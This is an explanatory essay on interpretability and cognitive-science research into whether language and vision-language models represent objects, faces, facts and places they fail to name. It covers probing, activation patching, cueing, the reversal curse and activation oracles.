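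The models' mistakes are more worrying than the delay. Tang and colleagues found that "Remove the jar from Box 2" makes the model attach a tag to the jar, and this tag makes it less likely to mention a jar in any box. This did no harm in the original test, because every object had a different name. So the researchers wrote texts that placed one pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, then removed the pill from Box 0. When asked about Box 3, the language model CodeLlama 13B wrongly left out the second pill 56% of the time, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B did so 27% of the time. Erasing the tag corrected nearly three-quarters of these errors, so in those cases the model was tracking the word "pill" rather than each pill separately.

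Good results on other tracking tests do not rule out this weakness. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) gave 48 people and several language models short stories about characters moving objects, then asked where one object was. When people had to write the answer, their accuracy fell from 87% for the simplest stories to 65% for the most complicated ones they read. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were almost always right at every level, and other models still did well when the objects had made-up names. But each object in a story had a different name, so a model could connect the sentences about it by looking for a repeated word. A harder test would be a story in which two identical keys are in separate drawers and Anna takes one to the kitchen, followed by a question about where the other key is.

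## Can a network match faces and shapes it has no name for?

Testing a network with pictures removes the repeated words that help a model follow an object through a story. To match two pictures of something that has no name, the network must compare them by something other than a name, and the experimenter can examine its activations as well as its answer.

### Four dots and one right answer

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) gave vision-language models several tasks of this kind in *Hidden in plain sight*. In one, a dot marks a part of an animal or object, such as a left leg, in one photograph, and four dots labelled A to D mark parts of a similar thing in a second photograph. The model has to pick the dot on the same part, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

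These models contain a *vision encoder*, which turns the picture into activations, and a language model, which uses the activations to write an answer. Fu and colleagues asked the complete model for a letter. They also bypassed the language model and chose the dot whose activation in the encoder was most similar to the reference dot's. With DINOv2 as the encoder, comparing activations identified the right part 54% of the time, and the complete model was right 23% of the time. When the photographs showed one scene from two viewpoints or in different light, comparing activations was right 82% of the time and the complete model 17%.

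The language model had received the information it needed, because comparing activations deep inside it by similarity still worked. Yet it chose answer letters in similar proportions when the researchers replaced the pictures with blanks. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, found something similar on an art-style benchmark. In a third of the questions, the model contained the right information but its answer did not reflect it. Neither group explained why.

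### Parts, shapes and faces without names

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that the language model matches things by finding a word for each. It can match two bicycle pedals through the word "pedal", but it has no word for the place where the handlebars meet the stem.

The researchers used the same four-option task under three conditions. In the first, the direct condition, the model had to give a letter immediately. In the second, it wrote out its reasoning first. In the third, the researchers ignored the model's answer, took the activations for a small square around each point, and chose the option whose activations were most similar to the reference's. They reported this third score for the language model's best layer, which slightly inflates it.

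On photographs of real objects, Qwen3VL-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, matched 65% of the named parts and 48% of the unnamed ones when it wrote out its reasoning. From its activations, 69% and 62% could be matched, so the gap between activations and answers was 4 percentage points for named parts and 14 for unnamed ones. Two of the weakest models, which scored close to chance, showed the opposite pattern. The unnamed parts have no short name, but they can still be described in words, for example as "the place where the handlebars meet the stem".

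Shahgir and colleagues therefore added things that are hard even to describe. They compared ten common shapes, such as a star and a circle, with random squiggles, and they compared celebrities with computer-generated strangers. All the faces were of East Asian men, so the models could not rely on sex or ethnicity. A celebrity counted as known to a model if the model could name him from at least one of four pictures. The table gives the percentage correct for the smallest and largest Qwen models in these tests.

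| Model and pictures | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, celebrities | 77 | 59 | 97 |
| 2B, strangers | 41 | 37 | 71 |
| 8B, celebrities | 84 | 85 | 93 |
| 8B, strangers | 66 | 64 | 74 |
| 2B, common shapes | 54 | 97 | 100 |
| 2B, squiggles | 29 | 27 | 74 |
| 8B, common shapes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8B, squiggles | 57 | 38 | 86 |

The smallest model scored 29% on squiggles, little better than guessing, though its activations contained enough information to score 74%. Larger models used more of the information in their activations. For squiggles, the gap between the activations and the better of the two kinds of answer was 45 points at 2 billion parameters, 43 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. For strangers' faces, the gap was 30, 17 and 8 points at the same sizes. All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not hold for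 the strongest models.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lack of a name hardly explains the gap for faces, which was 8.4 points for strangers and 7.6 for celebrities. The model's answers were 18 points more accurate for celebrities, but its activations were also 19 points better. It seems to have had less information about the strangers to begin with.

Written reasoning helped a lot when the model had words for the shapes, but it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on squiggles from 57% to 38%. In one example, the smallest model described the reference squiggle as a tangle with a "roof-like" top, found the same top on the wrong option, and chose it. The description was too loose to identify one squiggle, just as "dark hair, forties, narrow face" is too loose to identify one person. Reasoning sometimes hurt even when names were available, as when the smallest model's score on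 celebrities fell from 77% to 59%.

The researchers also looked for names inside the models with the logit lens, which reads a middle-layer activation as if it were about to produce the next word. In Gemma3-12B, one activation for a star gave "triangle" and "pointed" before "star". One for the singer Jungkook gave his name and then "BTS", the name of his group. An activation for a squiggle gave "legs". To measure how well such words distinguish two things, the researchers calculated

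distance = 1 − (words found for both things) / (words found for either thing)

For example, if the words for a star are "star", "pointed" and "shape", and the words for a circle are "circle", "round" and "shape", the two lists share one of five distinct words, so the distance is 0.8. Known shapes and faces had larger distances than unknown ones.

### Calling a squiggle "brick"

If the models fail because they lack a word for a shape, teaching them one should help. Shahgir and colleagues taught two small models names for ten squiggles, using questions such as "What is this shape called?" Each training question used a single picture with at most two shapes, so the models did not practise matching across pictures.

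Before this training, Qwen3VL-2B matched 29% of the squiggles. Afterwards it matched 86% when the names were ordinary words such as "brick" and "anchor", 70% when they were human names such as "Mary", and 63% when they were random strings such as "0QK2Z2". Gemma3-4B started at 31% and did best with random strings, reaching 65%, against 51% with ordinary words and 41% with human names. After the training, Qwen3VL-2B's written reasoning identified both the reference and option D as a brick and therefore chose D.

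The random strings are the most informative test of descriptivism. "0QK2Z2" gives no information about a shape, so it cannot have helped by describing one. It seems to have worked like the private label on a mental file.

But the training also exposed the models to each squiggle many times, and afterwards their activations matched the squiggles better too. Some of the benefit may therefore come from exposure, as it may for people who know a celebrity's name. A control could use the same pictures but shuffle the names from one picture to the next, so that a model got the same exposure without learning any stable names.

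### Learning to compare

In another experiment, the researchers trained the same two models directly on matching, using 1,000 pairs of squiggles and no names. Both models then matched 98.7% of new squiggles of the same complexity. They also matched mazes, which look nothing like squiggles. Qwen3VL-2B scored 99% on the simplest mazes and 63% on the most complex, up from 24% before training. Its score on strangers' faces rose from 41% to 60%.

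This training improved matching more than teaching ordinary names did, even though the words that the logit lens found for different shapes were less distinct. The model had no names for the mazes, so it could not have matched them by name. This is good evidence that a network can match things it has no words for, and that the original failures came from how the models had learned to do such tasks.

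The model could have compared detailed numerical descriptions of the outlines, so the result does not show that it can match shapes without descriptions. It might also have given each shape a temporary label, as language models do when they track which country goes with which person.

### Was the comparison fair?

The similarity measure had an advantage over the models because the researchers specified where the reference and the four options were, while a model has to find the labels itself. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) removed this advantage by training a probe on the activation at the position where the model gives its answer.

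Zhang's second picture contained exact copies of the shapes in the first, moved to new places. On squiggles, Qwen3VL-8B answered 41% correctly, the new probe scored 64%, and matching the marked regions by similarity scored 100%. Similarity matching was already nearly perfect on the vision encoder's output because the copies were identical pixel for pixel. The perfect score therefore shows only that the network preserved enough pixel detail to match exact copies.

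The gap between the scores of Zhang's probe and the model's answers differed by only 1.8 points between squiggles and nameable shapes. Names improved both scores but did not narrow the gap. After Zhang corrected for the 2-billion-parameter model's bias towards certain letters, a gap of 6 points remained for squiggles and none for nameable shapes. Names may matter more in very small models, though the uncertainty ranges for these two gaps overlap.

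A model that can name a shape may not make full use of the name. Qwen3VL-8B was good at naming the reference shape and at finding the letter beside a shape that Zhang named. Combining these two steps would have matched about 82% of the nameable shapes, but the model matched 63%.

Zhang also tested whether the model used the answer the probe could read. Removing or amplifying that part of the activation changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the model was apparently not using it. Such a state would not meet Harding's requirement that the system use the information.

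Zhang found a different problem with parts of real objects. Much of the information about the match in the picture's activations did not reach the activation at the answer position. The comparison seems to depend on a small set of attention heads that carry information from the first picture to the second. Training 32 of these heads, about 0.02% of the model's weights, raised accuracy from 43% to 71%. This agrees with Shahgir and colleagues' conclusion that models can learn to compare pictures directly.

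Together, the two studies make it likely that names help these models match things, but Zhang's results count against the claim that missing names explain the gap between activations and answers. *SOCO* (2026), a benchmark with 100 object categories, adds some support for the importance of words, because current models find a part better when a text names it than when another picture shows it. However, the text version uses only one picture, so models may do better because they don't have to compare two.

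### Failing to recognise, or failing to recall

When a question about a picture asks for a fact rather than a match, a model may answer wrongly because it doesn't recognise what is in the picture, or because it recognises it but doesn't produce the fact. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method for telling these two failures apart.

In one example, a model sees a photograph of Mukden Palace in Shenyang and wrongly places the building in Beijing. When the researchers ask whether it is Mukden Palace, the model says it is the Forbidden City, so it has failed to recognise the building. To pass the recognition check, a model must say yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. A model that always said yes would fail, and one that answered at random would pass one time in sixteen.

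If a model passes the check but gets the fact wrong, Vo and colleagues ask again with the name in the question, for instance "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?" If the model now answers correctly, it had the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture. If it still fails, they count the fact as unknown.

They tested four models on questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. Depending on the model, 9% to 23% of the examples failed the recognition check. In another 14% to 21%, the model recognised the thing but could answer only when the question named it, and in about 37% it failed whether or not the question named it. *Too Late to Recall*, by Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, describes such questions as having two steps. The model first forms a representation of the thing in the picture, then recalls facts about it. Vo and colleagues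 summarise that work as showing that recognition comes so late in the network that it blocks the second step.

This method can separate recognising someone from knowing facts about him, but the check depends on a name, so it cannot be used for a stranger. The wrong names are random choices from the same general group, such as other mammals, so a model that represents a leopard only as a "big spotted cat" could accept "leopard" and reject "hedgehog". Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass with a representation too coarse to support a factual answer.

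### Likeness or the same person?

Matching pictures does not require a name, but it may measure only likeness. Shahgir and colleagues made their sets of faces by giving an image generator one picture of each man and asking for four more, with different expressions, lighting, poses, clothes and hairstyles. They did not ask it to make anyone older, so a network could do well by encoding the shape of a face, without treating the images as pictures of the same man.

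The strangers do not exist, so a state that treated four pictures of a stranger as showing one man could at most have what Sawyer calls singular form. The smallest model's 71% on strangers therefore cannot show that its activations referred to anyone. The result also differs from covert recognition in a brain-damaged patient, who responds to someone they once knew.

The celebrity results are more suggestive, since knowledge of a man could help a model match pictures of him that do not look much alike. The smallest model's activations matched 97% of the celebrities and 71% of the strangers. But the celebrities might have been easier to tell apart. Testing InternVL3.5-14B could help check this. It failed to name any of the East Asian celebrities the researchers showed it, so they left the InternVL3.5 models out of the face-matching task. If its activations also matched celebrities much better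 than strangers, the advantage would probably come from the pictures rather than from knowing who the men were.

A better test would separate likeness from identity. Suppose the reference is a photograph of Ana at 25. One option shows her at 55, with short grey hair and glasses, and another shows a different woman of 25 with similar features and the young Ana's hairstyle. If the activations match the reference to the younger woman, they are tracking likeness. If they match it to the older Ana, and do the same for many other people, they are tracking something that stays with a person as her appearance changes.

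*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (2025) describes existing collections of photographs that show the same people at different ages, or both face-on and in profile. An experimenter would need to leave out anyone the model could name and add the lookalikes. Ideally, the vision encoder would rate each lookalike as more similar to the young Ana than the older Ana is. If a later layer still matched the young Ana to the older Ana, the encoder's overall similarity could not explain the match.

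A single photograph may not be enough, as it often isn't for people sorting pictures of strangers. The model should first see several pictures of Ana, and people should attempt the same trials for comparison. The experimenter should then replace the activations from Ana's picture with those from the lookalike's and check whether the model's choice changes, because Zhang's results show that a model may not use a match that a probe can detect. A model that passed would have recognised Ana despite large changes in her appearance, though it might still accept an identical twin who had aged in the same way.

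## Does a language model hold answers it fails to name?

Language models also fail to name things that a question describes in words. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, answers "BMW" about three times in four. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation. The model may never have learned who makes the bus, or it may have learned this and still produce the wrong name.

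### Scoring right answers against wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers, so that nothing depends on a single reply. Given some way of scoring answers,

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question, but the study used one phrasing for each.

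An *external* score uses only the probabilities of the model's output tokens, such as the probability of producing the answer, or of outputting "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An *internal* score may also use activations. Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear probe on other questions to estimate whether a candidate answer is correct, using the model's activation after the question and answer. They say a model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score gives a higher K than any external one.

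These are Gemma's scores for the Volvo question:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

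Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of producing them, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" comes last, so K is 3/8. When they are ranked by the probability the model gives to "True", "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" ranks above two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, so K is 1.

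K measures only the order of the answers. The probe's highest score was 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have excluded all six. With only six candidates, a random ordering would also put both right answers on top one time in fifteen.

The study covered roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each from three models. The probe beat every external score for all three models on all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

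For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. The researchers then added the recorded answer to the candidates. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only answers to which the model gave a probability below 1%.

A model may still be able to produce an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples. If the answer has probability p in each sample, it will be missing from all of them with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 37% when p is one in a thousand. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can make a model reliably give correct answers that it rarely gave before. It can't do this for an answer the model never produces, because there is nothing to reward.

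### How much of it is hidden?

A probe that compares answers to different questions may predict which are correct by recognising which questions are hard, without detecting the relevant fact. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that this shortcut doesn't help in comparing two answers to the same question, which is the only comparison K makes. Across different questions, a probe may add very little to predictions based on the prompt. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best prediction from prompt features.

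The information a probe finds may also be present in the model's output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. The model always scored "YES" above "NO", but the gap was larger for the valid conclusion 89% of the time. Requiring a larger gap to count an answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores was less than one percentage point.

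A general bias towards "YES" or "True" cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, because it raises the scores of right and wrong answers alike, and K depends only on their order. But their gap for Llama was small because the probability of "True" ranked answers nearly as well as the probe did. Much of the information the probe found in Llama's activations could therefore be obtained by showing Llama an answer and asking whether it was true. Gemma's larger gap is better evidence that some information does not reach the output.

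Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote out conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. Bad answers were often fragments. Gekhman and colleagues used short names, which should contain fewer such clues.

Another worry is that the probe may detect recall rather than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and that false answers based on learned associations produce activations much like those of true ones. "BMW" seems to be such a false answer, since BMW makes something called a B58. The probe scored it only 0.056 below "Volvo".

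### Stored facts that a question does not bring out

Researchers cannot train a probe on a commercial model whose activations are private. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore used only questions and answers to test 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

A fact counted as *encoded*, or stored in the model, if the model passed at least one of two tests. Both gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. In one, it had to continue the text, and in the other, it had to answer a question at the end. Passing meant that more than half of its gradable answers were right. For the fact to count as *known*, the model had to pass four ordinary questions without the passage, two in the same direction as the text and two in reverse. A fact that is encoded but not known is a *recall failure*,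 and one that the model never stored is an *encoding failure*.

The strongest models tested had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they answered directly, and 11–12% when they first wrote out intermediate text, called *thinking*.

Part of that difference comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, independently of the others. Then 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts would count as encoded and only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% as known, although the model did equally well on both kinds of test. Passes on related questions are presumably not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but the size of the gap alone is weak evidence of blocked recall.

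Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while recall failures became a larger share of the remaining errors.

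Thinking also helped most where the fact was already encoded. In models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had not known, but at most 20% of those that were not encoded. These were single facts that should not need a chain of inferences. Thinking made the models' answers more consistent, so it did not work simply by producing more varied guesses. The comparison still favours encoded facts somewhat, because a model may have missed only one of the four questions about an encoded fact.

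Some apparent recall failures are only differences in format. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 questions that a model answered correctly before further training and incorrectly afterwards, according to an exact-match grader. In 77% of these cases, the problem was the answer's format or wordiness. Calderon and colleagues used a language model as the grader, which should avoid most errors of this kind.

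### From the name to the description, and back

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They trained the models on statements about invented celebrities, each with a unique description. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that some celebrities always appeared with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always with the description first. After training on the sentence about Barrington, a model can say what she directed but cannot say who directed that film.

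This is puzzling if the model has something like a mental file on Barrington. A person who has put "directed that film" in a file should be able to reach the file through either the name or the film. The model behaves more as if it had stored the fact only under her name.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. To address it, the researchers train the model on every text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. The model would then also read, for example, "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington", and so practise producing the name after the film.

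Calderon and colleagues found a milder form of the effect in large commercial models. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the text and 74% when it ran in reverse. With multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder. They conclude that models learn the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

A simpler explanation of the multiple-choice result is that the options let the model use the fact in the direction it learned. Suppose the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and one of the options is Oasis. The model can start from "Oasis" and check where that band first played, without having to get from the club to the band. Thinking cut GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2, but it could work in the same way if the model lists likely bands and checks each one.

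### Giving away the first piece

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, borrowed a method from research on people who cannot find a word. They gave a language model the first token of the correct answer and let it finish, which they call *first-token cueing*. Their main results cover only answers of at least two tokens, so that the first token is never the whole answer.

Across 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions. In all but the three weakest models, it corrected 40–50%. Starting the answer with a random token made every model less accurate, so the benefit depended on which token was used. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer cues combined.

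But the first token also makes the answer easier to guess. Someone who knows only that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might well say "Paris". In studies of people, experimenters can check for guessing by asking participants whether they feel close to recalling the word. Sok and colleagues had no such reports from a model, so they used two other tests.

First, two Llama models answered without a cue, writing out their reasoning 16 times for each question. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 62% and 47%. The models could therefore reach many of the corrected answers without the cue, though with 16 attempts, some could have been lucky guesses.

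The second test controls for the information in the cue. The researchers paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities, and gave the model the first token of each answer on both questions. If one answer is Paris and the other London, the model continues from "P" and from "L" on each question. They matched the two tokens for the probability the model had assigned them, and used only questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates.

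If the cue worked only by narrowing down the options, the right and wrong starts should have similar effects. Llama 3.1 8B did change its original answer at similar rates, on 74% of the questions after the right start and 78% after the wrong one. But it continued the right start with more confidence than the wrong one in 67% of cases, where chance would be 50%. The other three models tested this way did so in 60–65% of cases.

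This is evidence that the models have some information connecting the question with its answer, beyond what the cue reveals. The signal is weak, since confidence favoured the wrong start in at least a third of cases. It also improved accuracy only slightly when the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and keep the most confident continuation. For two-thirds of the questions, at least one of the 36 led to the right answer, but the model was usually more confident in its own wrong start.

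### The experimenter supplied the name

None of these experiments tests for a state about a thing before its name is involved. Gekhman and colleagues add the answer to the question before probing the model's activation, and Sok and colleagues supply the start of the answer. Calderon and colleagues do not supply the name in their encoding tests, but they count a fact as encoded only if the model produces it. A model that represented Oasis well but had never learned the band's name would fail all of these tests.

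They can find cases where a name appeared in the model's training data but a question that should elicit it does not. This resembles the tip-of-the-tongue state, but it does not support the idea that a system could refer to something without having a name for it.

A defender can reply that the experimenter supplied wrong names as well as right ones. "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" were both on the list, so whatever made the probe rank "Volvo Buses" higher must have come from the model. Psychologists accept similar evidence about people. The hint that helped the patient PV name seven politicians did not tell her who they were. The defender can also point to answers that models reached by thinking, when the question contained no name or part of a name. Those models already had what they needed to get from the description to the right name.

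That is a good reply to the objection that the experimenter supplied the knowledge, but it does not show that the model represented Volvo Buses while it was reading the question. The model's weights could make "Volvo Buses" score well once it appears next to the question, even if the question alone had produced no activation about the company. To find out, an experimenter has to examine the activations before any answer appears.

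### A description with the name left out

A reverse dictionary works in this order, since it takes a description and returns a word. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used the task to study how language models represent concepts. A follow-up, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), describes the process in two steps:

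h = encode(description), then word = predict(h)

Here h is an activation the model computes from the description before it produces the word. "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" should both lead to the moon.

*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested three small models, Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini, on 200 everyday nouns, each with a description that did not contain the noun. If the noun were "corkscrew", the model would read what a corkscrew is for, followed by "This object is called". The study compared the activation at "called" with the activations at the end of "This object is called corkscrew" and of ten similar sentences with other nouns.

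The mean reciprocal rank at the best layer was between 0.73 and 0.91, depending on the model and the wording of the description. Chance was again 0.27. But the ten other nouns matched the target in familiarity and length, not in meaning, so an activation that represented only "kitchen tool" could also score well.

Activation patching was a harder test because it included a close competitor for each item (a bottle opener, say, for a corkscrew). The main version copied the activations for every word of the description into a prompt that described the object only as "thing thing thing". Copying them halfway through the network made the right noun roughly 900 to 16 million times as probable as copying those of an unrelated description did. This is unsurprising, since it almost amounts to inserting the description itself. The right description made the noun only about 2 to 47 times as probable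 as the competitor's description did. The activations seem to distinguish an object from a similar one, though much less sharply than from an unrelated one.

Copying only the activation at "called" had little effect at that depth. The noun became 6% to 16% more probable than with an unrelated description, and no more probable than with the competitor's. Three-quarters of the way through the model, copying that activation made the noun about twice as probable as copying the competitor's did in two of the models, and about 70 times as probable in Phi-3-mini. The similarity score also rose between those depths, from about 0.4 to between 0.68 and 0.90. Both changes would make sense if the information is first spread over the words of the description and only later collects at the end.

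By three-quarters of the way through the model, however, the activations may already encode the upcoming word. The logit lens, which reads activations as upcoming words, was near chance at the halfway point but scored between 0.39 and 0.62 at three-quarters. So the activation that best singles out the object also partly reveals its name. It seems to hold more than the upcoming word, because the similarity score was higher than the logit lens score at both depths, and removing two directions associated with the noun lowered the best similarity scores by less than 0.02. However, other information about the noun could have survived the removal.

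The third method, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a separate prompt, and the experimenter checks which word the model produces next. Its best scores, between 0.29 and 0.35, were barely above chance. Cárdenas Piepereit does not know whether Patchscopes or the similarity measure comes closer to what the models use, and makes claims only about the representational vehicle, not its content. The single-activation and logit-lens comparisons are weaker evidence than the main tests, because Cárdenas Piepereit added them after an internal review of the first results.

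### When the model cannot name the object

Each model failed to produce some nouns that it could still match to the right description when given both. There were 65 such items for Qwen2-0.5B, 33 for SmolLM2-1.7B and 39 for Phi-3-mini. Cárdenas Piepereit paired as many of them as possible with similar items that the model named, then compared the activations for each description with those for a paraphrase. If failing to name something went with a vaguer internal state, the two sets of activations should match less closely for the unnamed items.

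In Phi-3-mini, descriptions of unnamed items matched their paraphrases about as well as descriptions of named items did, with scores of 0.87 and 0.83. In SmolLM2-1.7B, unnamed items scored lower, at 0.78 compared with 0.93. With only 30 pairs, however, the uncertainty range for that difference included zero, and part of the difference was already present in the model's input word embeddings. Qwen2-0.5B had 15 pairs, too few to draw a conclusion. In a separate check on all three models, patching the description raised the probability of the noun less for unnamed items than for named ones, so unnamed items seem to have a weaker link to the word.

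Of these studies, the Phi-3-mini result comes closest to showing a stable state for something that a model cannot name. But a description and its paraphrase state the same properties, so "the tallest woman in Lyon" and "the woman in Lyon whom no other woman there matches in height" should produce similar activations even in a model that has no information about who she is. The two descriptions of the moon suggest a better test, because they have little in common apart from what they describe. A test could pair "the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club" with "the band that recorded 'Wonderwall'" and check whether their activations are more similar to each other than to those for descriptions of rival bands. The same check could be run on bands that the model fails to name.

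The items were also kinds of object, so even a perfect score would not show that an activation was about one particular corkscrew. In this design, the model's only contact with the object is through the description it has just read. If the activation picks anything out, it could simply be picking out whatever fits that description.

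## Can an unnamed representation be given a name afterwards?

In the reverse-dictionary tests, a model read a whole description and then had to produce a word. A description can also be spread over thousands of training examples, none of which identifies the object by itself. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could combine the information in such examples and then state what they described.

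### A city known only by its distances

The researchers gave code names such as "City 50337" to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They trained GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the distance or compass direction between the coded city and a known one. One statement gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the coded city, so that the model couldn't identify it from a near neighbour. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that they would not match figures the model had memorised.

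When asked afterwards which city a code name stood for, the model named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It probably worked out the locations during training, because it essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training statements in the prompt. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Both models are years out of date, and stronger ones would probably do better.

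The model identified the city by a description that nobody had stated. Each distance places the unnamed city on a circle around a known city. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third usually rules out one of them. In practice the description was less precise, because the model's predictions of distances to other faraway cities were off by 283 km on average, a little more than the distance from Paris to Brussels. A bias toward famous cities may therefore have helped it identify Paris.

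The experiment therefore does not support the view that reference is possible without descriptions, though it does show that the description need not appear in any sentence. "City 50337" worked much like Evans's "Julius", a name for whatever fits a description. The model also had names for the city throughout, "Paris" from its earlier training and "City 50337" from the first new example. It had to infer that both names referred to the same place, as astronomers did with Hesperus and Phosphorus.

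Treutlein and colleagues suspected that having a code name might help a model collect the clues, so they designed another test without one. The model learned to predict numbers that followed one of two hidden rules, such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3", and nothing in the text referred to either rule. When later asked to pick the two rules from a list, it did better than the baseline but still poorly. A geographical version could use a spot in the open ocean, where a model might learn to give distances to the spot accurately without having a name for it.

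### Training a second model to read the first

If a model can't put one of its states into words, another model might be able to. An *activation verbaliser* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations.

In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced a way of training verbalisers to answer questions about activations. In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to a larger and more varied set of tasks. An *activation oracle* starts as a copy of the model under study, the target. It receives a question along with some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add one of the target's activations v to the oracle's own activation h, after rescaling v to the same length:

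h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds, all with answers researchers already know. It answers questions about instructions the target received (such as whether to talk like a pirate), answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicts the words just before or after the ones the activations came from.

One test used versions of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without saying it. The word did not appear in their new training data, so they had to infer it from clues, much as GPT-3.5 did with the hidden city. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

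In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran the secret-word test on four oracles, which were right on 17% to 65% of samples. The confidence the oracles reported when asked did not predict whether they were right. One reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer about the word "blue". Accuracy rose for every oracle, and more than doubled for one, when the researchers had the oracles score a list of 20 candidate words instead of answering in free text. In free text, generic words like "secret" had competed with the right one.

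An oracle can learn only from questions that researchers can already answer. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, published in May 2026, avoid this restriction. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one model turns an activation h into a short text, and a second model turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training adjusts both to make

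|h − ĥ|²

as small as possible, so the text has to carry the information needed to rebuild h. The researchers score the result from 0, for always returning the average activation, to 1, for a perfect reconstruction. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

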